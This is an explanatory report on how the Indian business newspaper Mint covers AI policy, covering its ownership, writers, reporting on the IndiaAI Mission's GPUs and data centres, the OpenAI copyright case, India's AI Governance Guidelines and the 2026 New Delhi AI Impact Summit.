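# Mint (Livemint) and its coverage of AI policy in India

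## What Mint is and what its AI coverage consists of

Mint is an English-language Indian business newspaper based in New Delhi, with a website, Livemint, at livemint.com. It covers companies, markets and politics, and comes out every day except Sunday in nine cities, including New Delhi, Mumbai and Bangalore. Its owner, HT Media, is a listed Delhi company controlled by the K. K. Birla family. HT Media also publishes the general newspaper *Hindustan Times* and the Hindi daily *Hindustan*. Mint covers AI policy in news reports, unsigned editorials, signed columns, and articles reprinted from other publishers. Only the editorials give the newspaper's own opinion.

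### Owner, partners and editors

HT Media launched Mint on 1 February 2007 in partnership with *The Wall Street Journal*. The founding editor, Raju Narisetti, had been a deputy managing editor at the Journal. According to Creative Brands' *Josey Puliyenthuruthel John Named Editor-in-Chief of Mint*, the paper's mission at launch was to be an "unbiased and clear-minded chronicler of the Indian Dream". The partnership ended in 2014, and the two companies replaced it with a looser arrangement that includes a joint subscription and a syndication agreement under which Mint reprints Journal articles.

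In 2020 HT Media bought VCCircle, a news site about venture capital and private equity, and its sister technology site, TechCircle. The seller was News Corp, the Journal's parent company. Livemint shares articles with both sites, and the print paper's page on deals, technology and start-ups regularly runs their stories. A Mint story about an Indian AI start-up may therefore be by a VCCircle or TechCircle reporter, who works for HT Media but outside Mint's newsroom.

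Mint's owner, HT Media, made a profit of ₹38.6 crore (₹386 million) on its continuing businesses in the year to March 2026 and lost ₹87.7 crore (₹877 million) on those it has discontinued, according to its *Directors Report* (2026). Thin margins probably partly explain why Mint relies on shared and reprinted copy. Mint discloses its connection to HT Media when it covers the company's results. For example, Mint's *HT Media Swings to ₹51.36 Crore Net Profit in Q4* (2025) identifies HT Media as the publisher of Mint and *Hindustan Times*.

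R. Sukumar, the managing editor, succeeded Narisetti as editor in January 2009, according to *Changes at Mint* (2008) from exchange4media, an Indian trade site for media and advertising. Every editor since, except Vinay Kamat, has come from the team that started the paper. Kamat arrived in 2017 from *Khaleej Times* in Dubai. Ravi Krishnan left the post in January 2026, according to exchange4media's running list of HT Media news. The current editor-in-chief is Josey Puliyenthuruthel John, whom Narisetti counts among his earliest hires. The list, which runs to November 2026, shows no later change in the job.

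The website has its own editor. exchange4media's *Prashant V Singh joins HT Media Group as Editor, Head of LiveMint* (2026) reported in August that HT Media had appointed Singh, previously of the magazine *Business Today*, to head Livemint and its Hindi version. Both appointments are recent, so a 2025 editorial on AI gives Mint's opinion under an earlier editor, and the newspaper may no longer hold it.

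### The policy that Mint covers

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) leads on AI policy. Its main programme is the IndiaAI Mission. The government launched it in March 2024 with ₹10,372 crore (a little over US$1 billion), according to a ministry statement in New Kerala's *India AI Mission Builds Foundation with 38K GPUs, Indigenous Models* (2026). The money goes to computing power, Indian AI models and AI applications. Start-ups and researchers can rent graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run large AI models, at a subsidised ₹65 (less than a dollar) an hour. By February 2026 the Mission offered more than 38,000 GPUs, according to the government's press office, PIB. It had also picked 12 teams, from more than 500 proposals, to build what officials and journalists call sovereign models. These are built in India, trained largely on Indian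 data, and meant to make the country less dependent on foreign models. A shared library, AIKosh, held 7,541 datasets and 273 models.

New Delhi also hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the fourth in a series of meetings between governments. Britain held the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the dangers of the most advanced models topped the agenda. Seoul followed in May 2024 and Paris in February 2025. The word "safety" was dropped from the title after Bletchley, and by New Delhi the emphasis was on access and economic benefit. PIB, for example, contrasted India's subsidised chips with countries where a few corporations hold the advanced infrastructure. Abhishek Singh, the Mission's chief executive, also led the summit, according to Outlook Business' *India Has Become the World's Third Biggest AI Ecosystem*, an interview in which he looked ahead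 to another 20,000 GPUs.

### Four kinds of article

In a news report, a journalist describes what happened and attributes claims to the people who made them. Mint commits itself to the facts but not to a view on whether the policy is good. A typical example is *India AI Mission scales up with 16k GPUs, new models* (Das, 2025), in which Shouvik Das reported on 31 May 2025 that the government had approved 15,640 more GPUs for the Mission. Das calls this "empanelment", which means official approval of a supplier and its offer before any chips are installed. Some news reports have no named author. The one on HT Media's results ran under "Staff Writer", so an article without a named author is not necessarily an editorial.

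Mint's *Pragmatism marks our move to keep AI in line* (7 November 2025) is almost certainly an editorial, since it has no byline on the digital newsstand Magzter and argues a case from the first sentence. Editorials are unsigned because they give the newspaper's own opinion. This one discusses the AI Governance Guidelines, a voluntary framework that MeitY had published two days earlier and that relies on existing laws instead of a dedicated AI act. Mint called the guidelines "a pragmatic step forward" and held that how well they worked would show whether India needed an AI bill at all.

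The government has since moved towards a law. On 8 October 2026 Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister responsible, promised to release a consultation paper within a month. On 23 October he said that the risks of AI had crossed a threshold that called for legislation, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). The consultation paper was still not out on 6 December, and MeitY gave developments in advanced AI models as the reason, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). The opinions in Mint's 2025 articles on regulation are therefore about the earlier policy of doing without an AI act.

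A column is a signed opinion article that gives only its author's view. Five days after its favourable editorial on the Guidelines, Mint ran a column that also favoured them, *India's guidelines on AI governance will aid innovation*. Its author, the lawyer Rahul Matthan, had sat on the committee that drafted the Guidelines, and his column is not a second endorsement by Mint.

Mint also prints signed articles by people without a regular column, and these can criticise official plans. In *India Needs a Specialized Cadre for Truly Effective AI Governance* (January 2025), Garg and Sharan warned that an earlier government report on AI governance risked repeating old mistakes by centralising too much. They wanted specialists in each sector placed across governing institutions. Neither their criticism nor Matthan's approval was the newspaper's position.

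Syndicated articles are ones that Mint reprints from another publisher or a news agency. If Mint carries a *Wall Street Journal* story about an American AI laboratory, the reporting and any judgement in it are the Journal's. The choice to run the story is some evidence of what Mint's editors think their readers should know, but very weak evidence of what they think about AI. Copy from VCCircle and TechCircle falls between syndicated articles and Mint's own reporting, since HT Media owns those sites as well as Mint.

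### Who writes on AI policy

Das is the reporter who most often covers the IndiaAI Mission, writing about its chips, its suppliers, and the start-ups that get public support. Matthan and Jaspreet Bindra are the columnists who write regularly about AI.

*Rahul Matthan*, a profile page at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, lists Matthan as a partner at the law firm Trilegal, where he heads the technology practice, and as an adviser to India's Ministry of Finance on digital public infrastructure. That term covers the shared digital systems, such as those for identity and payments, on which the state and private companies build services. He has written two books on data and privacy and writes a weekly column for Mint, Ex Machina.

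Matthan therefore writes about AI rules as a commentator, a government adviser and a lawyer whose firm's clients may well have to follow them. To his credit, he disclosed the most direct of these connections, his committee membership, near the start of *India's guidelines on AI governance will aid innovation* (Matthan, 2025). He called it "gratifying" to see the recommendations adopted and added that it was up to the government to decide how to carry them out. These connections don't make him wrong about the Guidelines, but his praise of them is a drafter's account of his own work rather than an independent assessment.

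Leslie D'Monte is a technology journalist and the author of the book *AI Rising*. In his undated Substack profile, *Leslie D'Monte*, he describes himself as covering AI and digital policy and hosting "podcasts and the Mint newsletter". The profile does not show whether he was still writing on AI for Mint at the end of 2026.

### What a reader can see without paying

Magzter sells access to the print edition page by page. Non-subscribers can see the date, the city edition, the headline, usually the byline, often a one-sentence summary, and the first paragraph or two, sometimes cut off in the middle of a word. This is often enough for a news report, because reporters put the main facts first. The opening of Das's article includes the number of chips, the approval and the name of one of the three start-ups that were to use the chips for free.

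Opinion articles lose much more to the paywall, because a writer may concede a point in the sixth paragraph or turn against the policy in the last. In the free part of the November editorial, Mint approves of the Guidelines and says their efficacy will decide whether a law is necessary, but it doesn't explain how it would measure that efficacy or how long it would wait. Garg and Sharan's complaint and the bare outline of a remedy are free to read, but the argument connecting them is behind the paywall. Newspapers also tend to print a columnist's affiliations at the end of the column, which Magzter withholds, so the absence of a disclosure in the opening doesn't prove that Mint failed to disclose.

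Matthan's columns are the exception, because he republishes them free on his own site, also called Ex Machina, as "link-enhanced" versions with a pointer to the original in Mint. One copy of the site has posts up to 24 April 2025, which is too early to cover the Guidelines, but it gives a fair idea of his range. He writes about technology policy at large, and AI is one subject among many. Of the ten posts between 12 February and 24 April 2025, one, "Possible Futures", is about where AI may be heading, and another proposes geothermal energy as a source of power for Indian data centres. Others deal with refrigerated food, insurance and the electricity grid.

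The Mint writer whom people can read at length for free is Matthan, a columnist with a government advisory post, while the newspaper's own editorials are available only in fragments. Someone relying on the free text could easily mistake his outlook for Mint's. They also cannot count how often Mint has written about a subject, or conclude that it has not covered one. If no free opening mentions the possibility that AI causes human extinction, for example, the subject may still come up later in those articles, or in others that never appeared on the newsstand's free pages.

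## Reporting on the IndiaAI Mission and on Big Tech in India

### The GPU report of 31 May 2025

In *India AI Mission scales up with 16k GPUs, new models*, his report on the 15,640 newly approved GPUs, Das named Gnani.ai, one of the three start-ups that were to use such chips for free. Gnani.ai was to build a voice model with 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Das also named the company's backer, Info Edge Ventures, a useful detail for readers of a business paper.

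The free opening quotes nobody by name. Its only quoted words, "advanced reasoning capabilities", also appear in the Press Information Bureau's release from the previous day, *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). Apart from the investor's name, nearly everything in the opening matches the release. This is normal for a next-day report on a minister's announcement, but it means the description of Gnani.ai's model was an official promise about a model that did not yet exist.

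The opening omits much of the release. Soket AI, the second start-up, was to build an open-source model with 120 billion parameters for uses such as defence and healthcare. The third, Gan AI, was to build a 70-billion-parameter text-to-speech model. The Press Information Bureau also named the seven companies that had bid to supply chips and listed their lowest prices. A single Nvidia L4 cost about ₹45 an hour on demand, while a single Nvidia B200 cost ₹323. Since the chips differ so much, "16k GPUs" is a poor measure of how much computing power the Mission was gaining. Das may have covered some of this further down, behind the paywall.

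### Approved chips and working chips

The official number of new GPUs was 15,916, or 276 more than Mint's figure of 15,640. The bureau added the new chips to 18,417 from the first round of bidding to reach the government's two-round total of 34,333. With Mint's figure, the first round would have supplied 18,693. Both first-round figures are close to the "around 19,000" that Vaishnaw, the minister, had announced in January, according to Outlook Business' *IndiaAI Mission Empanels About 19,000 GPUs, Plans to Develop 6-8 LLMs*. The difference is too small to matter and probably comes from how officials divided the chips between the rounds.

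By mid-June 2025, suppliers had installed about 17,300 GPUs, half the approved total, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*, which drew on an *Economic Times* report. Two of the ten suppliers from the first round, Jio Platforms and CtrlS Datacentres, had not yet deployed theirs. Another, NxtGen, had installed 51% of its chips, and Cyfuture only 4%, according to Indian Infrastructure's *More than 17,000 GPUs installed under IndiaAI Mission*. Cyfuture had made the lowest bid in every category it entered in the second round, which meant that much of the cheap capacity on the government's price list came from a company that still had to obtain most of its hardware.

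After the government approves an offer, the supplier still has to buy and install the chips and connect them to the Mission's booking site, and officials then have to allot time on them before a start-up can use them to train anything. In his first sentence, Das accurately wrote that the government had approved the "empanelment" of the chips, but the headline's "scales up" is looser. Storyboard18's *IndiaAI Mission adds over 34,000 GPUs, backs 500+ proposals for foundation models* has the same problem.

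This does not show that the Mission was failing in June 2025. The second round was less than three weeks old. Suppliers from the first round had six months to install their chips, and Outlook Business gave their deadline as 7 August. The original plan was for a little over 10,000 GPUs, and the number already installed was well above that.

Installed chips can also go unused. In July 2026 Vaishnaw told Parliament that the government had sanctioned 9.3 million GPU hours for 237 projects, according to *IndiaAI Mission* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency ANI. The 38,000 GPUs that the Mission was offering by then could supply that many hours in about ten days. Either the chips were barely used, or the figure excludes the largest users. The second seems more likely, because Sarvam, the first start-up the government chose to build a sovereign model, was allocated 4,096 GPUs and could have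 used 9.3 million hours alone in about three months.

### "Free" chips

Das wrote in May that the start-ups would get their chips for free. The government usually says "subsidised", and the reported figures for the subsidy conflict. An unnamed source told the news site Moneycontrol that companies building foundation models, the large general models that others adapt, got a 100% subsidy on computing, while other users got 40%. Outlook Business repeated this, but in the same article put Sarvam's subsidy at ₹98.68 crore (roughly US$11 million) against a project cost of ₹246.71 crore, which is 40%. In a later document on the Mission, PIB described support of "up to 25% of compute costs" for start-ups building sovereign models.

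These numbers may measure different things, such as the discount on an hour's rental and the share of a whole project that the state pays for. Still, nothing in the official documents confirms that the chips were free. Mint's wording changed within three weeks. In *Sarvam AI Charts Full-Stack Future With Model, Apps*, published on 17 June, Das (2025) wrote that Sarvam had received "subsidized access", which is a safer description.

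### What Mint followed up

The June article is also better journalism, because Das looked at what a beneficiary of the Mission had produced. In May, Sarvam had released Sarvam-M, a 24-billion-parameter model. Some people praised its support for ten Indian languages, but others objected that Sarvam had built it on a model from the French company Mistral, which was awkward for a firm that the state was paying to reduce India's dependence on foreign models. The Press Information Bureau had listed Sarvam-M among the company's achievements without mentioning Mistral.

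Das also interviewed Sarvam's co-founder, Pratyush Kumar, who thought the criticism unfair and called the government funding "just incidental". That description is hard to reconcile with a subsidy of nearly ₹100 crore. The free opening includes his answer to the critics but names none of them.

In December 2024 the government told Parliament for the first time how it had divided the budget among the Mission's seven parts. Mint reported that computing would get ₹4,563 crore (a little over US$500 million) over five years, or 44% of the total (Agrawal, 2024, *Big chunk of India AI Mission fund to go into AI compute*). The article adds that the national budget that July had allotted the Mission ₹551.75 crore. That is only about a quarter of what an even split over five years would have provided, so funding was starting slowly. The emphasis on computing seems to have lasted. In February 2026 *India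 AI Mission* (2026), a budget analysis by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, found that the other parts of the Mission did not seem to be getting much funding attention.

By 2026 reporters could check early plans for the IndiaAI Mission against what had followed. In January 2025 Vaishnaw had hoped to support six to eight large language models. In July 2026 the government's list had 20 proposals, 12 for large language models and eight for small ones, according to ANI. Sarvam had promised a 120-billion-parameter model, and the list included one with 105 billion, along with Gnani.ai's speech model. In October 2026 Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reported that suppliers approved under a programme for Indian start-ups might also serve foreign customers.

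None of the free openings of Mint's articles follows up on the May promises. Das's June article came out the day after officials met the suppliers to discuss installation, but it opens with Sarvam's business strategy. By January 2026 he was reporting on private data centres. Mint may have checked the promises behind its paywall, but readers of the free text would learn only what the government approved in May 2025, not how much of it was running a month later.

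### Data centres and free subscriptions

Mint's reporting on Big Tech in India relies heavily on companies and officials, though it sometimes tests their numbers. When Google announced a $15 billion AI data centre in the port city of Visakhapatnam, Mint's *India's AI ambition supercharged with $15 bn boost from Google* (2025) compared the plan with a figure from Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest IT company, which had said that a 150-megawatt data centre costs $1 billion. On that basis, Mint estimated a cost of at least $6.5 billion, less than half of Google's figure. The free part of the article does not explain the gap. It quotes only S. Krishnan, MeitY's top civil servant, who welcomed the project and expected large sites to bring down the cost of computing.

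The next day Das published an explainer, *Why are Big Tech's AI data centres crucial for India?* The headline presupposes that they are. Das (2025) listed lower exposure to sanctions and other geopolitical disruption as one benefit of a local data centre. This is only partly convincing, because a site in Visakhapatnam may be safe from a cut undersea cable, but Google would still own it and have to obey American law. Das then asked whose needs such facilities would mostly serve, which is the right question, but the free text stops before his answer.

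On the same day, Mint published *The rise of data centres needs to be eco-friendly* (2025), an opinion article that has no byline on Magzter and is probably an editorial. It pointed out that India generates about 20% of the world's digital data but has only 3% of its data-centre capacity. Mint therefore accepted that India needed many more data centres, but argued that the country had to find ways to power them cleanly.

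In January 2026 Das reported in *New milestone awaits India's data centre bet* that, according to "executives and analysts", investment in data centres could grow by up to 20% that year and India's capacity could reach 2 gigawatts. Executives who are raising money have reasons to be optimistic, and one company in the article, Sify Infinit Spaces, was about to sell shares worth up to ₹3,700 crore ($410 million), mostly to pay for data centres. Das took that figure from the company's filing with the market regulator, which is firmer evidence than a forecast. In the free opening of the article, he gave no source for his statement that OpenAI was likely to invest in a 1-gigawatt site, although a site of that size would equal half the capacity projected for the whole country.

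In October 2025 the telecom company Jio began offering its users 18 free months of Google's Gemini AI Pro, worth ₹33,000 (roughly US$375). Its rival Airtel had made a similar offer with Perplexity, an AI search service, three months earlier. Mint's *After Airtel, Jio offers AI to woo high value users* (Grover, 2025) presented this as competition between telecom companies for customers. Such offers also let American AI companies reach a very large number of Indians before local competitors can. *Chatbot qualms*, a short unsigned item in Mint's opinion pages that December, came closer to this concern. It expressed hope that no single chatbot would dominate India, and recalled that free services had helped X and Meta take control of social media.

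### Copyright and HT Media's interest

HT Media, Mint's owner, has a direct interest in how Indian law treats AI companies. In January 2025 its digital arm, HT Digital Streams, asked the Delhi High Court to let it intervene in ANI's copyright case against OpenAI, which would allow it to argue as an outsider whom the ruling may affect. The court's order in *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. versus Open AI OpCo LLC* names ANI as the plaintiff and OpenAI as the respondent, so HT Media is not one of the two main parties. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Faces Copyright Lawsuit in India as Media Firms Claim Content Misuse*, citing Reuters, overstated its role by saying the publishers had filed a lawsuit.

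Mint covered the application on 28 January in *Media giants join global lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025), which names "HT Digital Streams (HT Media)" among the applicants, along with the digital arms of the *Indian Express* and NDTV and an industry body, the Digital News Publishers Association. The word "global" in the headline is misleading, since an Indian agency had brought the case in an Indian court. More importantly, the free opening does not mention that HT Media publishes Mint, although Mint's story on the company's results did. The text matches, almost word for word, Agrawal's *Top Media Houses Join Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2025), which appeared the same day in *Hindustan Times*, another HT Media paper. In Agrawal's summary, the publishers held that companies such as OpenAI break the law when they use news content without a licence.

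The Delhi High Court let the interveners argue only on points of law, according to the law firm CMS's record of the case, *ANI Media Pvt Ltd v. OpenAI OpCo LLC* (2026). In July 2026, the court issued an interim ruling on ANI's request for a temporary injunction. It found that OpenAI had not infringed ANI's copyright by training ChatGPT on ANI's articles, according to *Delhi High Court Rules on ANI's Copyright Claims Against OpenAI* (2026) from the European Commission's IP Helpdesk.

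Meanwhile, in December 2025, a committee of the government's industry department proposed letting AI developers train on any copyrighted work they could lawfully access, without asking permission, but requiring them to pay royalties through a single collecting body. Developers might also owe fees for past use. *GenAI builders may have to pay creators* (Kumar and Das, 2025) describes the plan and the committee's arguments for it, which include less litigation and lower compliance costs for start-ups. The part of the article that is free to read does not mention HT Media's interest.

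News publishers opposed the scheme even though it would pay them royalties, according to Storyboard18's *Publishers oppose DPIIT's AI licensing paper*. They objected because they would have lost the right to refuse, and because they thought a flat rate would undervalue original reporting.

A week after the news report, Matthan attacked the plan in his column on other grounds. The fee was to be a share of a developer's global revenue, and Matthan (2025), in *AI use of original work*, expected AI companies to pass most of it on to their customers. He called them "net winners" because paying the fee would protect them from copyright lawsuits, while the small creators the plan was meant to help would probably end up worse off. His point about lawsuits is strong, but the one about prices is weaker, at least in the short run, because companies giving away subscriptions to win Indian users can't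 easily charge those users more.

Matthan reached the same conclusion as the publishers, but out of concern for small creators, so his column is weak evidence that Mint was serving its owner. The news report is evidence against this, since its opening gives the committee's arguments for a plan that publishers disliked. Mint's failing here is that it does not tell readers, in the free text of either copyright report, that its owner had a stake in the outcome.

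## Coverage of Indian AI regulation and the New Delhi summit

### Matthan and the Global North

In early 2025 MeitY released a draft report on how India should regulate AI. Matthan reviewed it a week later in a Mint column, *The Report on AI Regulation*, which is free to read in full on his site.

He liked most of what the report recommended. He agreed that a special AI law was unnecessary because existing laws could deal with the new risks. He also backed a committee to coordinate AI policy between ministries and a technical secretariat to advise it. He reasoned that if misleading AI-generated adverts appear in finance, similar ones will probably appear in other industries, so regulators need a way to share what they learn. He welcomed the view that companies should report AI incidents to help prevent future ones, rather than to help the state assign blame.

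Matthan disliked the reasoning because he thought the drafters relied too heavily on principles from the rich countries of the Global North. He argued that each country weighs the risks of AI against what it stands to gain. In a rich country, AI makes a society that already works well more efficient, so the country can forgo some of the benefit if the risk looks too high. India has many people whom progress has not reached, and AI may be the only quick way to reach them. In Matthan's words, "AI is not a luxury. It is a necessity." He therefore thought India should accept risks that richer countries would refuse. He feared that officials who had absorbed Western caution would also enforce the rules cautiously, even if the written rules looked light.

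The strongest objection is that Matthan gives a good reason to think India has more to gain from AI, but none to think it has less to lose. People who lack good public services usually also lack lawyers, savings and officials who answer their letters. If an AI system wrongly strikes a poor Indian family off a welfare list, the mistake may harm them far more than a similar mistake would harm a family in Denmark. *Human-centric AI legislative framework in India*, an article on the legal site SCC Online, makes the related point that a fake video used in a crime can lead an Indian victim's community to shun them. That claim relies on a broad generalisation about India as a collectivist society, but the objection holds without it.

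Countries in "the Global North" also don't share one approach. The European Union has a binding AI act with strict duties for high-risk uses, while the United States and Japan rely mostly on voluntary measures. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech in Atlanta, was about as relaxed as Matthan. In *India's Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025), it preferred applying existing principles to inventing new ones for "a mythical generality called 'AI'". The drafters' principles worried Matthan, but he mostly supported the recommendations they led to.

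Even the European model may suit India better than he allowed. Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, wants India to borrow the EU's risk-based design while learning from Europe's mistakes. That design places the heaviest duties on the most dangerous uses, so a chatbot that advises farmers on seeds could avoid most of those duties.

Matthan's more convincing criticism was technical. India has a system through which people can let one institution share their data with another, and a "consent artefact" is the digital record of that permission. The drafters suggested giving everyone who builds or uses an AI system a permanent identity and tracking their activities through consent artefacts, to make clear who was liable for any harm. Matthan replied that the intermediaries who handle these records cannot establish permanent identities or see the data that passes through them. His objection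 carries extra weight because he has written a book in favour of writing legal rules into software.

### The Guidelines and Mint's editorial

In July 2025 MeitY appointed a committee to review more than 2,500 comments on the draft and write the final version. Its chairman was Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. An annex to Ravindran and colleagues' *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) confirms that Matthan was a member. MeitY had therefore brought in a critic of the draft to help rewrite it, but five of the eleven people listed worked for or advised the ministry or the IndiaAI Mission.

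The committee generally favoured regulating the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Existing regulators, such as the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) in finance, would each handle their own sector. Companies would adopt voluntary safeguards, some of which regulators might later make compulsory. Liability would depend on a company's role, the level of risk and how careful it had been. Under one of the seven guiding principles, "Innovation over Restraint", officials should prefer responsible innovation to caution, all else being equal.

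Ravindran and colleagues wrote that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage", given the current assessment of risks. But their long-term plan included drafting new laws as risks and capabilities emerged, and they thought some existing laws needed amending sooner. For example, they suggested changing copyright law to allow large-scale training of AI models while still protecting copyright holders. Matthan had criticized the draft for failing to recommend something similar. The document does not show whether he persuaded the committee or it already agreed with him.

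In his column of 12 November 2025, Matthan disclosed that he sat on the drafting committee and had also served on the RBI committee that first proposed the seven principles. He had therefore helped shape the "pro-innovation tilt" he praised through his work on both committees. His earlier column on the draft appeared months before MeitY formed the drafting committee, so he had no seat on it to disclose then.

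Mint gave its own verdict on 7 November in "Pragmatism marks our move to keep AI in line". Magzter does not label the piece an editorial, but the lack of a byline and the "our" in the headline suggest that it is one.

Mint called the Guidelines pragmatic partly because India had no AI law, the government had yet to implement the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, and a planned Digital India Act was still pending. Mint also cited an estimate from NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, that AI could add $1–1.4 trillion to India's GDP by 2035.

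The first of these reasons is also an argument against the Guidelines. The committee argued that India could do without an AI law because existing laws covered most of the harms, and it listed the data protection act among those laws, but the act protects nobody until the government implements it. Mint's second paragraph contains the basis for this serious objection, but the part of the article that is free to read treats the gap as a reason to welcome the Guidelines.

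Mint's test for whether India needed a law was how well the Guidelines worked. That test is sensible but hard to apply, because it depends on records of what goes wrong, and the committee left a working system for reporting AI incidents to the medium term. Until then, a shortage of recorded harm could mean either that the voluntary approach was working or that harm was going unrecorded. Malhotra, in *What It Will Take for India's New AI Governance Guidelines to Work*, set a more demanding standard, which was that the Guidelines had to deliver "tangible protections" for citizens and build public trust. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, wrote in The Wire that it had pressed MeitY for an enforceable, rights-based framework.

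Mint also contrasted the Guidelines with "rigid regulatory models of the West". Like Matthan's Global North, this phrase describes the EU's approach fairly well but the US federal government's badly.

Between the editorial and Matthan's column, Mint ran an explainer by Samiksha Goel, *What's in India's first rulebook to govern AI?* (Goel, 2025), which outlined the six areas the Guidelines cover, from infrastructure to institutions. In under a week, Mint had published a favourable editorial, a neutral explainer and a favourable column by one of the drafters. The free text of these three articles includes no critic of the Guidelines.

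### Bindra's hopes for the summit

*The 2026 Impact Summit Could Become the Bretton Woods of AI*, a column by Bindra, appeared on 31 July 2025, about six months before the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi (Bindra, 2025). At Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in 1944, 44 countries agreed on rules for the world's currencies and founded the International Monetary Fund and what became the World Bank. Bindra hoped that India would similarly lay down how AI should serve people, and that the summit would be more than "another gathering of talking heads".

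Bindra called New Delhi the third major summit, but it was the fourth. He left out Seoul and placed Paris six months after Bletchley Park, when the gap was fifteen months. Seoul took place six months after Bletchley Park, so he seems to have merged the two. The BJP politician Meenakashi Lekhi got the sequence right in ThePrint's *India must build its own AI stack* (2026), while The Wire's *Long Queues, Poor Planning and Allegations of Theft* mentioned Seoul but omitted Paris. Bindra's argument holds despite the mistake, though an editor should have caught it.

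The comparison with Bretton Woods turned out to be far too generous, because the signatories of the New Delhi declaration did not set up an institution with money or powers. The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) contains the word "voluntary" ten times. In it, the signatories mostly "take note of" a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful uses, a network of scientific institutes, and principles for retraining workers.

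### What Das reported

Das (2026) reported on the end of the summit for Mint on 21 February in *India's AI gala sidesteps noise to chart roadmap*. At a closing briefing, Vaishnaw told reporters that "over 70 countries" had signed the declaration and that the total would probably be close to 80 by the end of Saturday. He also said that all parties had already signed, which seems inconsistent with expecting more signatures.

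The minister's forecast was too low. By that evening the count was 88 countries and international organisations, according to the public broadcaster's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (News On AIR, 2026). The final list from India's Ministry of External Affairs has 92 names: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Das was right to put the early number in quotation marks, but the final count of 92 is the better one to cite.

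China, Russia, Britain and the United States all signed the text. This is a diplomatic success for India, since Britain and the United States had held back from the consensus in Paris a year earlier. But this text was also easier to sign because it asks for so little.

Mint had seen an early copy of the declaration, and Das named five of its "key points of consensus". All five are in the final text, but he described only one as voluntary, while the final wording makes them all voluntary. "Consensus" is also a strong word for initiatives that most signatories only noted. His copy may have differed from the final version.

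Das reported that two Indian conglomerates, Reliance and Adani, had announced a combined $210 billion of investment in data centres. Reliance's share is about $110 billion over seven years and Adani's is $100 billion through 2035, according to The Wire's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Together they would spend roughly $26 billion a year if both keep their promises and spread the spending evenly. The free part of Das's article gives only the total, which makes the spending look more immediate than it is. It also mentions a $1 billion fund for AI start-ups and the launch of models by three start-ups with government funding. The launches are a more concrete result because the models already existed.

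Das was franker about the disorder than his headline suggests. He wrote of "organisational hiccups", but also reported exhibitors' complaints that security restrictions had marred at least two full days of the five-day expo, a serious disruption for a small company that had paid for a stand. Fortune's *Inside India's AI Impact Summit* (2026) gives details missing from Mint's opening. Organisers cleared exhibitors out at midday without warning to make room for a visit by the prime minister, and some delegates walked for miles because the roads were closed and there were no taxis. One woman queued for two hours after a three-hour journey. The Wire reported that Vaishnaw apologised for the first day.

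Despite this, Das wrote that industry participants widely saw the summit as valuable for networking, partnerships and finding talent. They have the most to gain from such an event, and the opening does not name any of them.

### The dispute over safety

Critics of the summit thought it had been a trade fair, good for networking, partnerships and talent, with little on the dangers of AI. In *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India, the Indian centre of the Carnegie Endowment, rejected the complaint that the summit had been about access and development and had "left frontier risks behind", meaning risks from the most advanced models. Her guest, Ravindran, had chaired both the Guidelines committee and the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI, so he was defending his own work to a sympathetic interviewer.

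Ravindran's best-known figure does not support him well. According to the podcast's summary, over 60% of the summit's events focused on "safety, trust, and cross-border collaboration". In the transcript, which Carnegie made with AI and warns may contain errors, he offers the figure as an estimate and puts "access" first among the subjects it covers. The critics had said that access pushed safety aside, so a count that includes access cannot show that they were wrong.

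Ravindran had better evidence in the two things his group produced. The Trusted AI Commons was a shared library of tests and good practice for countries with little data or money. A guidance note, endorsed by 22 countries, set out the issues that a national AI policy should address. He acknowledged that the Commons had not received enough money to develop anything of its own, and he thought almost none of the countries would have backed the note if it had told them what to do. Leading AI companies also made commitments at the summit, but the ones he described were about considering the Global South and publishing data on how people use AI, and two companies declined to sign.

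Ravindran also defended the change of emphasis. He said that where AI might bring people basic health care and schooling, a tiny chance of extinction is the wrong place to start the conversation. This is close to Matthan's argument of a year earlier, and much of it is reasonable. For example, a hospital in Bihar that wants to use a chatbot needs to know whether it gives safe answers in Bhojpuri, and few people at Bletchley Park were working on that.

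Still, the critics were largely right about the declaration, which never uses the word "safety". On that subject, the signatories referred only to "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI and to "potential security aspects" that need more study. The New Delhi programme did cover safety, mostly in the sense of making ordinary uses of AI reliable, but governments agreed on almost nothing about the most advanced models. The free opening of Das's article comes closest to the subject when it names the Trusted AI Commons.

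### The turn towards a law in 2026

Within weeks of the summit, Indian politicians began to move away from the position that Mint had praised. Mint may well have covered this shift behind its paywall, but it is unclear how. The reports below are from other publications, including *Hindustan Times*, and do not represent Mint's views.

In March 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a comprehensive AI law, according to Khaitan & Co's *Global AI Brief* (2026). On 13 April MeitY set up the AI Governance and Economic Group through an office memorandum, *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (MeitY, 2026). The group was to coordinate policy across ministries and regulators and issue guidelines to hold companies accountable. Vaishnaw chairs it, and its members include the government's chief economic and scientific advisers, according to *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*,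 a newsletter from the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

The Guidelines committee had recommended such a body, as had the draft report more than a year earlier, with Matthan's approval. The opinion article *India's AI group is a coordination committee* (ThePrint, 2026) was more critical. It pointed out that the memorandum ran to a single page and argued for a council with real authority under the prime minister. But officials told Aryan (2026), in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*, that the group would go beyond coordination and push for a single legal framework for all AI companies operating in India.

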